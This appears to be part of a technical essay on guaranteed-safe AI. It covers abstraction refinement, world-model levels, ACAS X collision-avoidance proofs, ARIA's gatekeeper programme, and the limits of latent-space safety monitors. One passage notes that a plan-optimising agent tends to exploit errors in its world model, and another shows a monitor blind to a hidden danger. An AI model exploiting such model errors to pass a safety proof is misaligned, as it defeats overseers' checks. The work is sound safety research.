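In every use of the loop, refinement removes false alarms by comparing the abstraction with the concrete model. It doesn't compare either of them with the world, so it can't find a step that the concrete model lacks. If the equations for the tank omit rain through the open hatch, splitting abstract states won't reveal the omission.

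Refinement can make an abstraction unsound for the real system. Suppose the level sensor is exact in the concrete model, but the real one can be off by 1.5 metres. That error is enough for the pump to lift the water from 5.4 to 8.4 metres, which is the same step from [2, 6) to (8, 10] that the replay ruled out as spurious.

The coarse table was sound for this tank. Even with the bad sensor, the pump is always on below 2 metres and always off from 6 metres up. In between, the table allows both. The table's alarm was correct, but the refinement removed it because the concrete model was wrong about the sensor.

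A finer table is also more sensitive to small errors in the concrete model. With a sensor error of 10 centimetres, the pump can run at 4.05 metres and raise the water to 7.05 metres. The refined table has no step from [4, 6) to [6, 8], so it is unsound, although the tank still can't overflow.

A builder should therefore put sensor errors, delays and disturbances into the concrete model before starting the loop. Recording why each path was judged spurious also helps. For the tank, the reason was that the pump never runs above 5 metres. Each reason is a claim about the real system, so the record shows which facts the proof depends on and what to test on the real machine.

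### Interval MDPs for random systems

If the steps are random, the abstraction can be an interval Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is a model in which an agent chooses actions whose outcomes are random, and an interval MDP sets lower and upper limits on the probability of each step.

For example, suppose the tank's leak in each step is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 metre. The water drops below 4 metres in the next step with probability 1 if it starts at exactly 4, and with probability 0 if it starts at 5 or more. The probability of a step from [4, 6) to [2, 4) therefore lies somewhere between 0 and 1, which is uninformative. From the smaller cell [4, 4.5), it lies between 0.5 and 1.

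A program can bound the probability of success over a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step. In each cell, it assumes the worst probabilities within the limits and picks the action that does best against them. This gives a lower bound, and assuming the most favourable probabilities gives an upper bound. A wide gap between the two bounds is the sign of a coarse abstraction, since there is no single path to replay. Gracia and Lahijanian present an algorithm that refines the cells until the gap is smaller than a margin the user chooses.

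With one common method of building interval MDPs, the algorithm may never finish because the gap is not guaranteed to close. This method divides the noise into pieces as well as the state space into cells, then computes the reachable set of next states for each cell and piece of noise. The lower limit on the probability of moving to a given cell is the total probability of the pieces whose reachable set fits entirely inside that cell. The upper limit is the total probability of the pieces whose reachable set touches it.

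For example, suppose the tank's level is in the cell just above 5 metres, the pump is off, and the builder cuts both the level and the leak into 1-centimetre pieces. Combining a cell with a leak piece gives a set 2 centimetres wide, which never fits inside one cell, so every lower limit is 0. Two leak pieces touch each next cell (except the two at the ends), so the upper limit is 2%, although the true probability is about 1%.

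The model can then place all the probability on half of the cells, as if the leak were never more than half a metre. The true probability that the water drops below 4.5 metres is about 50%, but the bounds are 0 and 99%. With 1-millimetre pieces, the bounds are 0 and 99.9%.

A set-valued MDP, the richer model that records probabilities for clusters of labels, avoids this. In the tank, each leak piece has a probability of 1% and leads to one pair of neighbouring cells. The model leaves open only how that 1% divides between the two. Only one pair straddles the 4.5-metre mark, so the bounds are 49% and 50%, and smaller pieces bring them closer together. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the bounds converge if the range of distributions the model allows for each cell shrinks to nothing. This happens in set-valued MDPs under assumptions that also rule out sudden jumps in the equations.

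They also tested both models on a temperature controller, which had to bring the temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps while keeping it between 19 and 22. After eight rounds, with 1,280 cells and 256 noise pieces, the set-valued model's gap was within 2%, while the interval model's gap had not improved. The trend was similar for a simulated cart in two dimensions.

The problem comes from how this method computes the limits, not from interval MDPs themselves. A builder can calculate the tank's probabilities directly, and the lower and upper limits are then both exactly 1% for every next cell except those at the two ends.

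### The number of cells

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The vehicle's state in Peper and colleagues' guide has three dimensions, two for position and one for heading. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells, and dividing each into sixty gives 216,000. The state of a robot with 13 joints has 26 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint. Ten intervals per dimension give 10^26 cells, and a computer processing a billion cells per second would take about three billion years to process them all once.

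Predicates don't remove the problem, because k predicates can produce up to 2^k labels. Alur, Dang and Ivančić write in *Progress on Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems using Predicate Abstraction* that the work of computing the steps out of a label also grows exponentially with the number of predicates.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, prove that some of this growth is unavoidable. They treat an abstraction as a form of lossy compression. The compressed message is the cell in which a run starts, and the model reconstructs the run as the set of all abstract paths from that cell. They measure error as the squared distance between the real run and the furthest point the model allows, averaged over the run's steps and the starting states.

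For deterministic systems without control inputs, they derive a lower limit on this error for any abstraction with a given number of cells. If ε is the square root of the error and n is the number of dimensions, the minimum number of cells grows in proportion to (1/ε)ⁿ. Halving ε therefore multiplies this minimum by 8 in three dimensions and by about 67 million in 26.

The lower limit is close to the smallest possible error in at least one case, the doubling map. This map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer calculated its smallest possible error exactly, and it is twice their lower limit. By their formula, each additional step in the run also nearly doubles the number of cells needed for the same error.

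But the theorem concerns accuracy, and a safety proof may need little accuracy. The tank's middle label covers 4 metres of water, yet three labels are enough to prove that the tank doesn't overflow. In some systems, well-chosen cells also avoid much of the growth. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer describe systems that converge exponentially to a resting point. A builder can divide the space into nested shells around that point, so that every run moves inwards at least one shell per step until it reaches the innermost. Over a long run, the average error then depends almost entirely on the size of the innermost shell. The same number of shells works in any dimension, provided the builder knows a function that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step.

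Uniform grids can be far from the best choice. For a three-dimensional nonlinear system, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer built grids with between 1,000 and 1 million cells, and the squared error was generally about 100 times the lower limit. Reducing squared error by a factor of 100 at this dimension takes 1,000 times as many cells, so an abstraction that reached the limit would need only a thousandth as many cells for the same error, though the paper doesn't show that one exists for this system.

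A builder can also keep the number of cells fixed and move their boundaries. The tank needed a fifth cell only because the builder had put a boundary at 6 metres. If the builder moves that boundary to 4 metres, the cells are [0, 2), [2, 4), [4, 8] and (8, 10]. No step leads from any of the first three cells to the last, so four cells are enough.

*S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) automates this for systems with a known controller. It measures how far the abstract paths can stray from the real run and approximates this distance with a smooth function of the boundaries. An optimiser then moves the boundaries step by step in the direction that reduces this function. Wherever the boundaries are, the program computes the successors from a linear approximation plus a bound on its error, so the abstraction stays sound throughout. In three case studies, the smooth function correlated strongly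 with the exact measure, was faster to compute and helped to reduce false behaviour.

The method requires known, deterministic equations that can be differentiated twice, so it does not apply to the tank, which switches suddenly at 4 metres. It also reduces false behaviour everywhere, whether or not that behaviour matters for the requirement, whereas counterexample-guided refinement adds detail only where a path to danger requires it. The printed formula for turning a label back into a cell is off by one and gives the neighbouring cell, so anyone implementing it should check the indices.

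Neither method makes a full grid in 26 dimensions feasible. Some builders divide the system into parts and abstract each one separately, which helps only if every part has few dimensions. Others compress the state with a learned encoder and then divide the much smaller latent space into cells, but they need separate evidence that the compression is sound.

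## Justifying the world model against the real system

Refinement does not establish whether the concrete model matches the real machine and its surroundings. A builder needs measurements, inspections and expert judgement to show that it does. Each kind of evidence supports only some of the four conditions (coverage, start, steps and danger).

### Fitting a model around measurements

Control engineers call a model reachset-conformant if every measurement of the real system lies within the set of outputs the model can reach. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) requires this property before transferring a proof from the model to the real system. If a model of a tank allows levels between 4 and 5 metres after some step and the measured level is 5.2 metres, the model is not conformant.

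*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how to build such a model. The engineer starts with a deterministic model, taken from physics or fitted to separate data, and adds uncertain quantities to it, then looks for the smallest range of these quantities for which the model's reachable sets contain every measurement. For the tank, the deterministic model might have a leak of half a metre per step. If 99 one-step test runs show leaks between 0.1 and 0.9 metres, the engineer widens the leak to that range. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, find such ranges by linear programming, even when the starting model is nonlinear. They keep the equations fixed and use the range to account for whatever the equations omit, so the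 engineer doesn't need to know why the leak varies.

The data can also bound the chance that a new run falls outside the range if the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Each of the 100 runs (99 old and one new) is then equally likely to have the largest leak, so the new leak exceeds all the old ones with a probability of at most 1%. The same bound applies to the new leak being the smallest, so the probability that it falls outside the range is at most 2%. The assumption fails if somebody opens the hatch after the tests, or if a new controller takes the tank to levels that the old one avoided.

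Engineers who guess the range of disturbances in advance tend to guess too low. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) describes experiments with real robot arms in which engineers assumed a disturbance size and then looked for model parameters consistent with all the measurements. Often no such parameters existed, and the engineers had to enlarge the assumed disturbances by hand.

Conformance also covers only the quantities somebody measures. If nobody records the pump's temperature, the test can't show that the pump is about to jam. Conformance therefore supports the step condition for the measured quantities, and supports the danger condition only if those quantities reveal the danger.

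### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. In the last column, the test at level 2 and the audit at level 3 come from their paper, and the other entries follow from the conditions for soundness.

| Level | World model | Evidence that it covers the real system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | None, since there is no mapping; only tests of the agent itself |
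| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Measurements that fall within its predictions, in the situations of the intended use |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Sufficient weight on models made by people, such as published scientific ones |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The audit, and data on the causes that the model leaves out |
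| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | The checked proof, and inspections showing that the equipment fits its assumptions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Only evidence that the hardware runs the verified program |

At level 1, developers usually report an average error, which is poor evidence for safety. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that average error can fall while a safety-relevant decision gets worse. A driving simulator might get better at simulating empty roads, which fill most of the recordings, and worse at simulating pedestrians who step out between parked cars. A black-box model can still be conformant, and Lützow and Althoff build such models entirely from data, but nobody can tell by inspecting one where it will fail outside that data. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity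 of the Learned Environment* proposes that whoever deploys a system should first validate the simulator for that use, since a flaw in the simulator can spread to every system trained or certified with it.

Level 2 replaces the single simulator with a probability distribution over possible theories. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this because many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, while a distribution can represent uncertainty. Exact Bayesian inference over theories usually takes too much computation, so they rely on approximations that improve with more of it. For the tank, an engineer could check how much weight the distribution gives to a theory in which rain enters through the hatch, though this check finds only omissions that somebody has already thought of. If the weight starts at zero, no amount of data will raise it, because Bayes' rule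 updates a weight by multiplying it. If the weight is 1% and the tank is sure to overflow under that theory, the guarantee has to include that 1% in the risk of overflow.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting language models write the world model as a program, which could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined 410 such world models. Of the 135 that described games, 134 passed a mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The language models added unsupported structure in games, while most of them left out necessary structure in open-ended situations.

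An extra move for an opponent makes the model more conservative, but an extra move for the agent can make the proof unsound, because it may rely on an escape that doesn't exist. Leaving out a person or an outcome can hide a danger. The choice of game predicted agreement with the reference better than the choice of language model did, which suggests that the hard part is deciding what to represent.

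Auditors at level 3 have to look for such omissions as well as check the arrows that are drawn, because each missing arrow in a causal model is an assumption that one thing has no direct effect on another. For the tank, they would need to consider the hatch, the lorry and the maintenance crew, and records of accidents at other tanks would probably help more than the diagram.

Level 4 replaces expert judgement with a proof from physics. Conservation of mass implies that the water level can rise only if water comes in. But the laws of physics don't determine whether the hatch is shut, so the proof has to assume that it is, and somebody has to check. Ammann raises the related problem that people who receive a proof from elsewhere need good reason to believe it is about their system. The proof would also take an immense amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce this by layering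 approximate models, as science describes fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

Level 5 needs no mapping to the surroundings because it makes no claims about them. "The program never starts the pump at a reading of 4 metres or more" can be true in every possible world, but it doesn't rule out an overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not what happens as a result.

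A system can mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it. A proof that uses both is only as well supported as the weaker model.

### People as sets of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they propose to model people nondeterministically. The world model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviours. The model does not assign probabilities to a person's choice of behaviour, though a single behaviour in the set may itself be random.

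Suppose a hospital robot moves at 1 metre per second and must stop before anyone can touch it. Stopping takes one second and half a metre. If people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, somebody can cover 2 metres in that second, so the robot must start braking when a person is 2.5 metres away. The proof doesn't require a model of why people walk where they do.

A model that specifies a set of possible behaviours also stays sound when habits change. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. That would make a model that had learned how often drivers cut in wrong, but a model that allowed them to cut in at any time would still be sound.

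Allowing for more human behaviours makes the model less precise. To allow for people who run at 5 metres per second, the robot has to brake at 5.5 metres, and in a busy corridor it would hardly move. If the set contained everything that people can physically do, it would include tampering with the robot's brakes, and few useful specifications would still hold. The builder has to exclude some behaviours, and each exclusion is a claim about people that needs evidence.

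### A collision-avoidance system compared with a proof

Aviation researchers have written down such exclusions, proved a theorem from them and compared the result with ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing in the 2010s, intended for all large aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. Its core is a table of scores for each possible piece of advice. Its designers computed the table from a simplified random model of encounters. The table defines about 29 million regions in five dimensions, too many for a direct proof.

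In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) built a separate model in which danger means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. The advised pilot changes vertical speed with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, or a third for more urgent advice, until the aircraft complies. Apart from that, the pilot may do anything the advice permits. For each piece of advice, the researchers used a theorem prover to establish a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which every permitted flight path avoids danger. One version of the theorem allows the pilot a delay before responding.

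They then looked up the system's advice in 4,461,600 states, all head-on encounters with no earlier advice to the pilot, and assumed the pilot responds at once. In 44,306 states, or about 1% (the paper prints 1.2%), the advice fell outside its safe region. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any advice to help. In the other 32,782, different advice would have been provably safe.

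In one example, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approach each other at 200 feet per second, so they meet after 20 seconds. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If nothing changes, the pilot's aircraft passes more than 400 feet above the intruder. But the system advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off with an acceleration of a quarter g, the aircraft climbs only about 70 more feet, and the intruder is about 30 feet above it when they meet.

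Advice outside the region doesn't always lead to danger, because the system can strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proved larger regions that allow for one later correction, and checked a newer version of the table at all of its 648 billion states. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores. When the first advice had to be safe on its own, about 15 billion of 196 billion states failed even though safe advice existed. When a later correction was allowed, between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion states failed. Most of the earlier disagreements were thus false alarms from a model that left out later corrections.

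With the slowest pilot response the researchers considered, the number of remaining failures rose from 32 million to 899 million as they gave the pilot more freedom to accelerate.

The comparison connects the proof to a table of advice, not to aircraft in flight. It assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds and covers only the states stored in the table, although the real system interpolates between them. For these reasons, Jeannin and colleagues call it a test, not a verification. Radar recordings can help show whether pilots fly as the model assumes. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) examined recordings from European airspace for TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, and found that pilots often don't follow the advice correctly. A pilot who ignores the advice takes a step that the model doesn't contain, so the theorem doesn't apply to that flight.

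Later work removed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots. The intruder may change its vertical speed within limits and, in one of the models, its horizontal course. The paper proves that if the advice is in the safe region, the pilot receiving it always has some manoeuvre that avoids danger, provided the intruder is less manoeuvrable. The 2015 theorem covered every response that the advice permits, whereas this one shows only that a good response exists, so the pilot has to choose well.

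### The price of small errors

Dalrymple and colleagues gave the bound (1 − p)ⁿ for a model that is wrong with probability at most p at each of n steps. Over 10,000 steps, this is about 0.37 if p is 0.0001 and 0.99 if p is 0.000001. For small p, the bound is close to e^(−pn), which depends only on the product pn. The bound tends to zero as n grows without limit.

The formula requires p to bound the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier error. An average error rate over many runs is not enough. Suppose every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one error, at a random step. The chance of an error at any given step is then 0.0001, but no run is error-free, so the formula's guarantee of 0.37 is false. If only the average is known, the correct bound is 1 − pn, which is zero here. For p = 0.000001 and the same n, it is still 0.99.

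Showing that p, the probability of a model error per step, is small takes a lot of data. If a builder observes N independent steps without a model error, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To support p = 0.000001, the builder needs about 3 million error-free steps. That value of p gives a 99% guarantee for only 10,000 steps, so the test has to be 300 times as long as the period it covers.

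Running the whole system for 3 million steps without an accident would support much the same claim without a model. The model is still useful because a builder can test its parts separately and away from danger, and can reuse the evidence for a new controller. That reuse is valid only if p also holds in the situations the new controller leads to. An agent that searches for the most rewarding plan that passes the proof will tend to find plans for which the model is wrong in the agent's favour, so its p may be much higher than in the test data.

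Some models are slightly wrong at every step, for example because they ignore wear. For these models, p is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing after the first step. A supermartingale certificate can tolerate such errors if they are small. Suppose its value starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and the model's errors let the expected value rise by up to 0.000001 per step. The probability of reaching danger within n steps is then at most 0.01 + 0.000001 × n. For an agent that acts once a second, this bound reaches 0.02 after 10,000 steps (just under three hours) and 1, where it guarantees nothing, after 990,000 steps (about eleven and a half days).

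Steady wear could raise the value by exactly that amount at every step and make danger certain after 990,000 steps, so the bound is not overly cautious. Regular inspection helps if it confirms that the value is back at 0.01 or below. With an inspection every 10,000 steps, each interval is safe with probability at least 98%, whatever happened before. Over a million steps, the probability of staying safe is then at least 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, whereas the certificate without inspections guarantees nothing. For longer periods, the builder needs a smaller error or a system that can recover from it.

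### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of software-testing tools, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed-safe AI moves the safety problem into the world model instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

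Other critics cite engineering practice. Engineers formally verified parts of the Perseverance rover's software before it landed on Mars, but no proof covered the landing. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. These critics add that nobody can measure the full starting state of a human body or a city, and that AI has so far helped more with proofs than with models.

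Supporters reply that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature does stay below 50. The model also doesn't need a complete description of the starting state. An over-approximation can leave out any detail whose effects it bounds, which answers the objection that everything would have to be simulated in full detail.

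Over-approximation doesn't resolve the worry about omitted causes, as a dispute over synthetic DNA shows. Critics argue that to prove a DNA sequence harmless, one would have to simulate a virus in a whole human body for years. Supporters propose a simpler, cautious test that rejects the sequence if any protein encoded in the virus could help it enter a human cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of over-approximation. But the critics also note that a sequence can do harm in other ways, for instance if somebody inserts it directly into a cell's DNA, and making the test for cell entry more cautious wouldn't detect that.

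A model builder can sometimes account for an unknown cause by bounding its effect. If the tank's model allows the level to change by up to a metre in either direction for any reason, it covers rain without representing it explicitly. The proof then fails, as it should, because the water can rise from 7.5 to 8.5 metres. The remedy is to add an overflow pipe or a locking hatch to the tank, because improving the model wouldn't stop rain from getting in. Engineers often change a system to make a simple model of it true, but they can't do this with a city or a stranger's computer.

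Supporters give the simulation used to train Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot as an example of a useful inexact model. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers approximated the rubber with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to win games against people.

The spring model shows that an inexact model can be useful, but this does not establish that it is sound. A player can win while misjudging one shot in ten, but a safety proof needs an error bound that holds for every shot. Supporters acknowledge that the spring model has no certified error bound, and they would rely on monitoring during operation to detect when it fails. The critics are right that nobody has yet justified the model.

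That work is feasible for some contact tasks. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) modelled two robots with three degrees of freedom each. They added uncertainty to the motion and to the switch between touching and not touching, and chose the parameters so that the model contained all the recorded behaviour. The same could be done for the bat, though worn or damp rubber might behave in ways the recordings don't cover.

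How much of this is necessary depends on the specification. To prove that the robot's arm never reaches the opponent, a builder needs limits on the arm's length, position and speed, but no model of the rubber. To prove that the ball never hits the opponent, the builder needs a bound on every bounce, and the proof will fail if the bound is too wide. The supporters' claim that a model need not be exact is strongest for specifications like the first.

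Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that the most worrying AI systems could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a safety proof requires a model that covers every path the system might take, including those nobody has tried, while the system itself needs a model that works along its chosen path and can correct its mistakes on the way. An AI system could therefore be dangerous long before anyone can build a sound model of its surroundings.

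Moving the difficulty into the model can still be worthwhile. The ACAS X proof turned a vague question about air safety into specific claims that radar data can refute, such as how hard a pilot accelerates after receiving advice. The benefit is small where nobody can list the claims. Even supporters of the approach consider it best suited to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids, and unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

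### The change in ARIA's programme

Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that set out in early 2024 to put these ideas into practice. It planned to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

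By May 2026, when Ammann had become programme director, the programme had cancelled its strand for developing specialised AI systems and moved the strand's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than expected, so the abilities that the strand was meant to develop would probably soon arrive without it. Dalrymple also thought the programme would more likely than not have found no team worth funding. Ammann also attributes the new direction to the lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

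Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Cybersecurity also makes it easier to justify the concrete model. A firewall is itself a program, so a builder can prove much of the link between model and system. The remaining gap concerns the hardware and the ways an attacker could get around the firewall. The programme attributes its shift to cybersecurity to the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks and the faster feedback in information technology, not to this easier justification. The shift is therefore not an admission that world models of physical systems are infeasible,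 but it does mean that evidence about them will take longer to arrive.

Ammann still plans to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and wants a modelling language that can express both probabilistic and non-probabilistic uncertainty. For scientific models of the climate or the economy, the thesis suggests that verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness, which would not show that such a model covers the real system. One team in Ammann's programme is modelling the supply of medicines, and began by interviewing more than 80 people in the industry.

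## Testing whether a learned encoder discards what safety depends on

Nobody has equations for how sweets spill from an open bag, and a robot handling the bag has little more than camera images. Developers therefore use neural networks to learn an encoder, which turns each observation into a latent state, and a latent model, which predicts how each action changes that state. The conditions for soundness stay the same, but training determines what the latent state keeps, so the encoder may discard the quantity that safety depends on.

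### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. Images labelled "safe" or "failed" train a classifier ℓ, which gives a negative value to latent states in which sweets have already spilled. Recognising a spill is not enough, because once the arm has yanked the bag upwards, no later movement can prevent one. The filter therefore computes a second value, V, for each latent state z:

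V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over all actions of V(z′) }, where z′ is the predicted next latent state.

V is negative if z is a failure or if every action leads to a state with a negative V. The states where V is zero or more form an invariant of the latent model, provided the robot takes the best action. The filter lets the robot follow its usual policy while V is positive and overrides that policy when V turns negative.

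V cannot be computed exactly when the latent state has hundreds of dimensions (544 in one of the simulations), so the filter approximates it by reinforcement learning on runs that the latent model predicts. In one simulated task, the filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered imitation-learned policy. But Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to build the latent model and the classifier, so the robot would do its best to avoid failure only in its own representation of the world.

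A classifier's output also tends to jump at the edge of failure, so V gives little warning and the filter intervenes abruptly. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trained a smoother classifier and computed V from a wider range of actions. A real robot arm then completed its task safely in 80% of trials, up from 38%. This improvement doesn't show whether the latent state contains what safety depends on.

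### The margin for model error

Lutkus and colleagues proved conditions under which a barrier function over latent states also holds for the real system. Let φ be such a function, with positive values meaning safe. In the latent model, φ must never fall faster than a fixed rate α times its current value. It must therefore fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never crosses zero.

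The latent model is not exact. Let γ be the largest difference, over all concrete states in the region of interest, between the true velocity of the latent state and the velocity the model predicts. Let L be a bound on the slope of φ. The prediction error can then change the rate at which φ falls by at most L·γ, so on the real system:

rate of change of φ ≥ −α·φ − L·γ

When φ has dropped to −L·γ/α, the first term equals +L·γ and cancels the second, so φ can't drop further. The states with φ ≥ −L·γ/α so form an invariant of the real system. With a slope bound of 0.5, a model error of 1 and a rate of 4, the margin is 0.125. The real system is safe if every latent state with φ ≥ −0.125 is in the induced safe set, which contains the latent states that no unsafe concrete state maps to. The same margin applies to systems that move in steps.

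A developer can use this result to decide what to measure, with two caveats. First, γ is a worst case, so a low average prediction error doesn't bound it. Second, γ concerns only how the latent state changes. If the encoder drops a pan's temperature, mistakes about the temperature show up in γ only if the temperature affects something the encoder keeps.

### A danger that leaves no trace

Mootz and colleagues turned this second caveat into an impossibility proof with a system of only two variables. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. With a control input u, the variables change at these rates:

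rate of x₁ = u
rate of x₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂

The system is safe as long as h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂ is not negative, where ℓ is now a positive constant. For example, x₁ could be a robot's position in front of a wall and x₂ how much too hot its battery is. A negative a means that excess heat makes the battery heat up further.

The latent state is z = x₁, and the latent model "z changes at the rate u" is exactly right, so γ is zero. The latent barrier φ = 1 − z meets the barrier condition. If the robot stands still at x₁ = 0, φ stays at 1. If the battery also starts at its normal temperature, x₂ stays at zero and h stays at 1. But if the battery starts slightly too hot, with x₂ = 0.1, a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, then after t seconds x₂ is 0.1·eᵗ and h is 1 − 0.05·eᵗ. The system becomes unsafe after about 3 seconds, and after 10 seconds h is about −1,100 while φ is still 1.

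Both runs have the same latent state and the same input at every moment. Any monitor that uses only the history of z and u therefore gives the same output in both, so it can't raise an alarm in the dangerous run without also raising one in the safe run. Comparing the latent model's predictions with what happens doesn't help, because the prediction error is zero in both runs.

A different barrier doesn't help either. To certify safety, φ(z) must be no higher than h at every reachable concrete state that the encoder maps to z. At z = 0, h falls without limit, so no value of φ(0) is low enough. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, which doesn't apply when the induced safe set is empty. The set is empty here because every latent state is the encoding of at least one unsafe concrete state.

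The proof needs x₂ to be hidden, unstable and able to reduce safety without limit, all at once. Changing any of these makes a certificate possible, at least in principle:

- Suppose heat affects the motor, so that x₁ changes at the rate u + c·x₂. One can then recover x₂ by subtracting u from the measured rate and dividing by c. If c is 0.01, though, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 1 in x₂.
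- If a is positive, the battery cools by itself and x₂ stays within a band as long as x₁ does.
- If the harm levels off, for example because h contains ℓ·tanh(x₂), which never exceeds ℓ, then 1 − z − ℓ is a valid certificate.

Few physical quantities grow forever; a battery, for example, eventually burns out. A certificate therefore formally exists, but if every latent state has a fire as its worst concrete state, the certificate is never positive and so is useless. A builder therefore needs to know how much safety can vary among concrete states that share a latent state.

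### The fiber defect

The concrete states that share a latent state z form the fiber over z. Mootz and colleagues pick one reference state on each fiber and define the fiber defect D(z) as the largest drop in h from the reference state to any other reachable state on that fiber.

In the example of the car braking in front of a wall, the encoder keeps the distance and drops the speed. Let h be the distance to the wall minus the car's stopping distance, and let the reference state be a stationary car. At its top speed of 30 metres per second, the car needs 60 metres to stop, so the fiber defect is 60 metres. If a limiter caps the speed at 15 metres per second, the encoder stays the same but fewer states on each fiber are reachable, so the maximum stopping distance and the defect both fall to 15 metres.

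The transfer bound combines the defect with the margin for model error. Suppose φ(z) is no higher than h at the reference state of each fiber, and let D̄ be the largest defect on any reachable fiber. For every run that starts with φ at or above −L·γ/α, at every moment:

h ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(L·γ/α + D̄)

The first inequality holds because h is at least φ(z) at the reference state and at most D(z) lower at the actual state. The second uses the invariant from the previous theorem. The lower limit is negative, so the bound does not yet prove safety. To prove safety, the builder has to subtract both margins from φ and check that the lowered function still meets the barrier condition. If it does, the system stays where φ is at least D̄, and h is never negative there.

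The dynamics can bound the defect. If a hidden quantity starts within V₀ of zero, decays at rate a, and is pushed by at most κ, it stays within V₀ + κ/a of zero. Two states on the same fiber are therefore at most 2(V₀ + κ/a) apart.

Mootz and colleagues worked through an example with the two-variable system, where b is 1, ℓ is 0.5, x₁ stays at 0.5 and x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. If a is 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8. The barrier is 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, so h is at least 0.1. This bound is exact, because h equals 0.1 when x₂ starts at 0.8. The general formula would be much too cautious, because it allows x₂ to reach 1.425 in either direction. This gives a defect of up to 1.425, which is too large for the bound to prove safety.

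The hidden variable settles at a higher value when cooling is slower. At a = 0.5 the worst-case h reaches zero, and at a = 0.1 it is −2. The barrier is 0.5 in all these cases.

### A matrix test for linear systems

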